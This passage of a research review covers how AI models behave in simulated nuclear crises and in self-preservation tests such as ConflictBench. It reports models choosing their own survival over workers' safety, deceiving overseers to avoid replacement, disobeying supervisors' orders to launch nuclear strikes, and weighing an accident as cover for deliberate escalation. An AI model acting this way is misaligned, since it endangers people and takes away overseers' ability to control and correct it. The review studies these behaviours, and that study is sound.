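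| Claude: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 was slightly behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. A simpler explanation is that the opponent can no longer retaliate on the last turn, as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Payne acknowledges that it also can't isolate the effect of the deadline, because the deadline games had different stories. Two of them involved an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government.

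### Reasoning about the adversary and about civilians

Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. The models often described each other accurately but drew the wrong conclusion. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, yet predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 then chose 950, and an accident escalated that move to all-out war.

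Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as a way to apply pressure. Gemini threatened to attack population centres if its opponent did not stop all operations. GPT-5.2 tried to limit the damage even when it escalated, and planned one set of strikes while "explicitly avoiding population centers". None of the models expressed horror at the use of nuclear weapons.

The rules did not penalize civilian deaths, so GPT-5.2's limits on its targets are some evidence of concern for civilians, though the model may also have been imitating the language of military planning.

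### Nuclear decisions as single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice that models give on single decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation, 25 on arms control, 25 on stopping another state's nuclear programme and 25 on whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked eight models every version of every question five times.

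In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. In the arms control scenarios, it could only recommend cooperating or not cooperating.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Against arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 53% |
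| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 52% |

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but it reached step 450 or higher in every one of Payne's deadline games. The benchmark puts much less pressure on a model because it has no final turn and no opponent that takes territory from a cautious player.

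Restraint in a crisis did not predict cooperation elsewhere. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often and usually rejected arms control. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

The arms control figures may understate how cooperative the models are. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate under certain conditions.

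The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines.

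### Whether instructions or moral framing changed the choices

Neither study tested a moral instruction, such as a request to consider civilian deaths. Payne varied only the scenarios. Jensen and colleagues increased the pressure by adding sentences suggesting that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was an option. When the sentences mentioned a strategic strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

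Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested ways to reduce escalation. They reran a version of Rivera's war game with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and asked it to write private thoughts about de-escalation before each move. Its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and its few nuclear attacks stopped. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Reducing the randomness of its output lowered the score by up to 48%, without asking the model to show restraint.

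A prompt can therefore make a model more restrained, though the evidence comes from one small model and a scenario that started without a conflict. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their aims. Models may also fail to follow instructions under pressure. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that models in a simulation sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

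### When the AI has something to lose

The models in these crises acted for a state, whereas *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts between human safety and an AI's own survival or goals. In one of its 150 scenarios, an AI that supervises a factory can prevent an explosion and save the workers only by diverting power in a way that destroys the AI. The model acts over several turns in a text simulation, and some versions include video of the results.

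Zhao and colleagues adapted their scenarios from an earlier test that asked for a single decision. The table compares how often models put human interests first in the two tests. The last two columns come from a follow-up, which put models that had already saved people under growing pressure to save themselves instead.

| Model | Single decision | Several turns, text only | Reversed a safe decision, text only | Reversed, with video |
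|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 65% | 8% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 47% | 5% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 89% | 57% | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 47% | 72% | – |

Failures in the longer test came after about five steps on average, so a single question would have missed them. But the drop between the first two columns does not prove that the models' priorities changed, because the longer scenarios also required the models to carry out a plan. The reversals are better evidence of change, since those models had already made the safe choice. However, each rate comes from at most a few dozen cases.

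The models did worst when nobody was in immediate danger. In the text version, GPT-5 put people first in 84% of scenarios where it had to sacrifice itself to protect them, but in only 52% of scenarios where it could avoid being replaced by deceiving its overseers. For Gemini, the figures were 80% and 10%. GPT-5's high scores call for caution because it also wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, although its judgments agreed with human reviewers' in 89 of 100 cases.

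### What the simulations can show

Simulations differ too much from deployments for their escalation rates to be good predictions. Payne's tournament had only 21 games between fictional states, and seven of the nine nuclear powers have said that humans will keep control over nuclear use. Payne, like Jensen and colleagues, replies that models can still influence a decision by supplying the assessments and options that leaders see. In that role, the instability of their answers is worrying however artificial the scenarios are, because an official who asks once and gets a recommendation to threaten nuclear war may not know that the same question would often produce a different answer.

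The assigned roles are a more serious problem for Payne's results, because a model that never conceded anything may simply have been playing the role it was given. One profile described an unpredictable leader with a high tolerance for risk. In one scenario, the model was told that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another that survival required "decisive nuclear action".

Payne replies that models given the same roles behaved very differently. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear alert. So the role did not determine the outcome, but all the models might have been milder in a different role. Payne did not run a version in which a compromise counted as a good result.

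### Whether restraint invites aggression

GPT-5.2's results in games without deadlines seem to support the view that restraint invites aggression. It lost all four games against other models, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Its larger nuclear arsenal did not help because its opponents did not expect it to use the weapons. Unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma have the same weakness, since others can defect against them without being punished.

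However, the scoring made this result likely. The side that escalates further gains territory, and whatever one side gains the other loses, so a restrained player cannot win by reaching a settlement that benefits both. Real nuclear powers, by contrast, share a strong interest in avoiding war. The two copies of GPT-5.2 ended their game almost level and without a nuclear strike, while in another scenario two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. The scoring does not reward the first outcome, though most people would prefer it.

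Nuclear moves and threats also usually failed to make opponents back down. After one side made a nuclear move, including alerts and threats, the other de-escalated 25% of the time. Conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") led to de-escalation in 27% of cases. When Claude won by escalating, it did so mainly by taking territory and rarely by persuading an opponent to back down.

An agent can also defend itself without escalating first. A crisis version of tit-for-tat would refuse to give up ground under threat but match any concession. It would need to forgive some accidents, because 86% of Payne's games included at least one, and an agent that retaliated for every accident could start a war that neither side wanted. No model offered a concession, so the tournament cannot show how well this strategy would work.

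### Understanding an adversary

*Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what others believe, know and intend. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent should use it in a conflict only if the two sides have different information and the agent either cannot work out a solution by analysis or thinks that one side is much more sophisticated than the other. Otherwise, the effort may be wasted. Nuclear crises usually meet these conditions, since each side hides its intentions and nobody can calculate the right move.

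But a better understanding of an adversary does not make an agent more peaceful. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised an equally dangerous spiral but chose step 725 because it thought that backing down would encourage its rivals. Claude also considered using one of its accidents as cover for a deliberate escalation, since its opponent could not know that the first move was unintended. It could instead have explained the accident in a public statement.

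In the game of chicken from the first section, two agents that both know their opponent will swerve can make opposite choices. A selfish agent holds its course, because it gets 4 that way instead of 3. If it were less certain, it would hold its course only if it thought the opponent more likely than not to swerve, so learning that an opponent is cautious can make it more aggressive. An agent with a prosocial weight λ gets 4 + 5λ by holding its course and 3 + 6λ by swerving, so it swerves if λ is above 1.

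That agent also swerves if it expects its opponent to hold course, since a crash is worse for both. An opponent that understands this can hold course without risk and take the 4 points every time.
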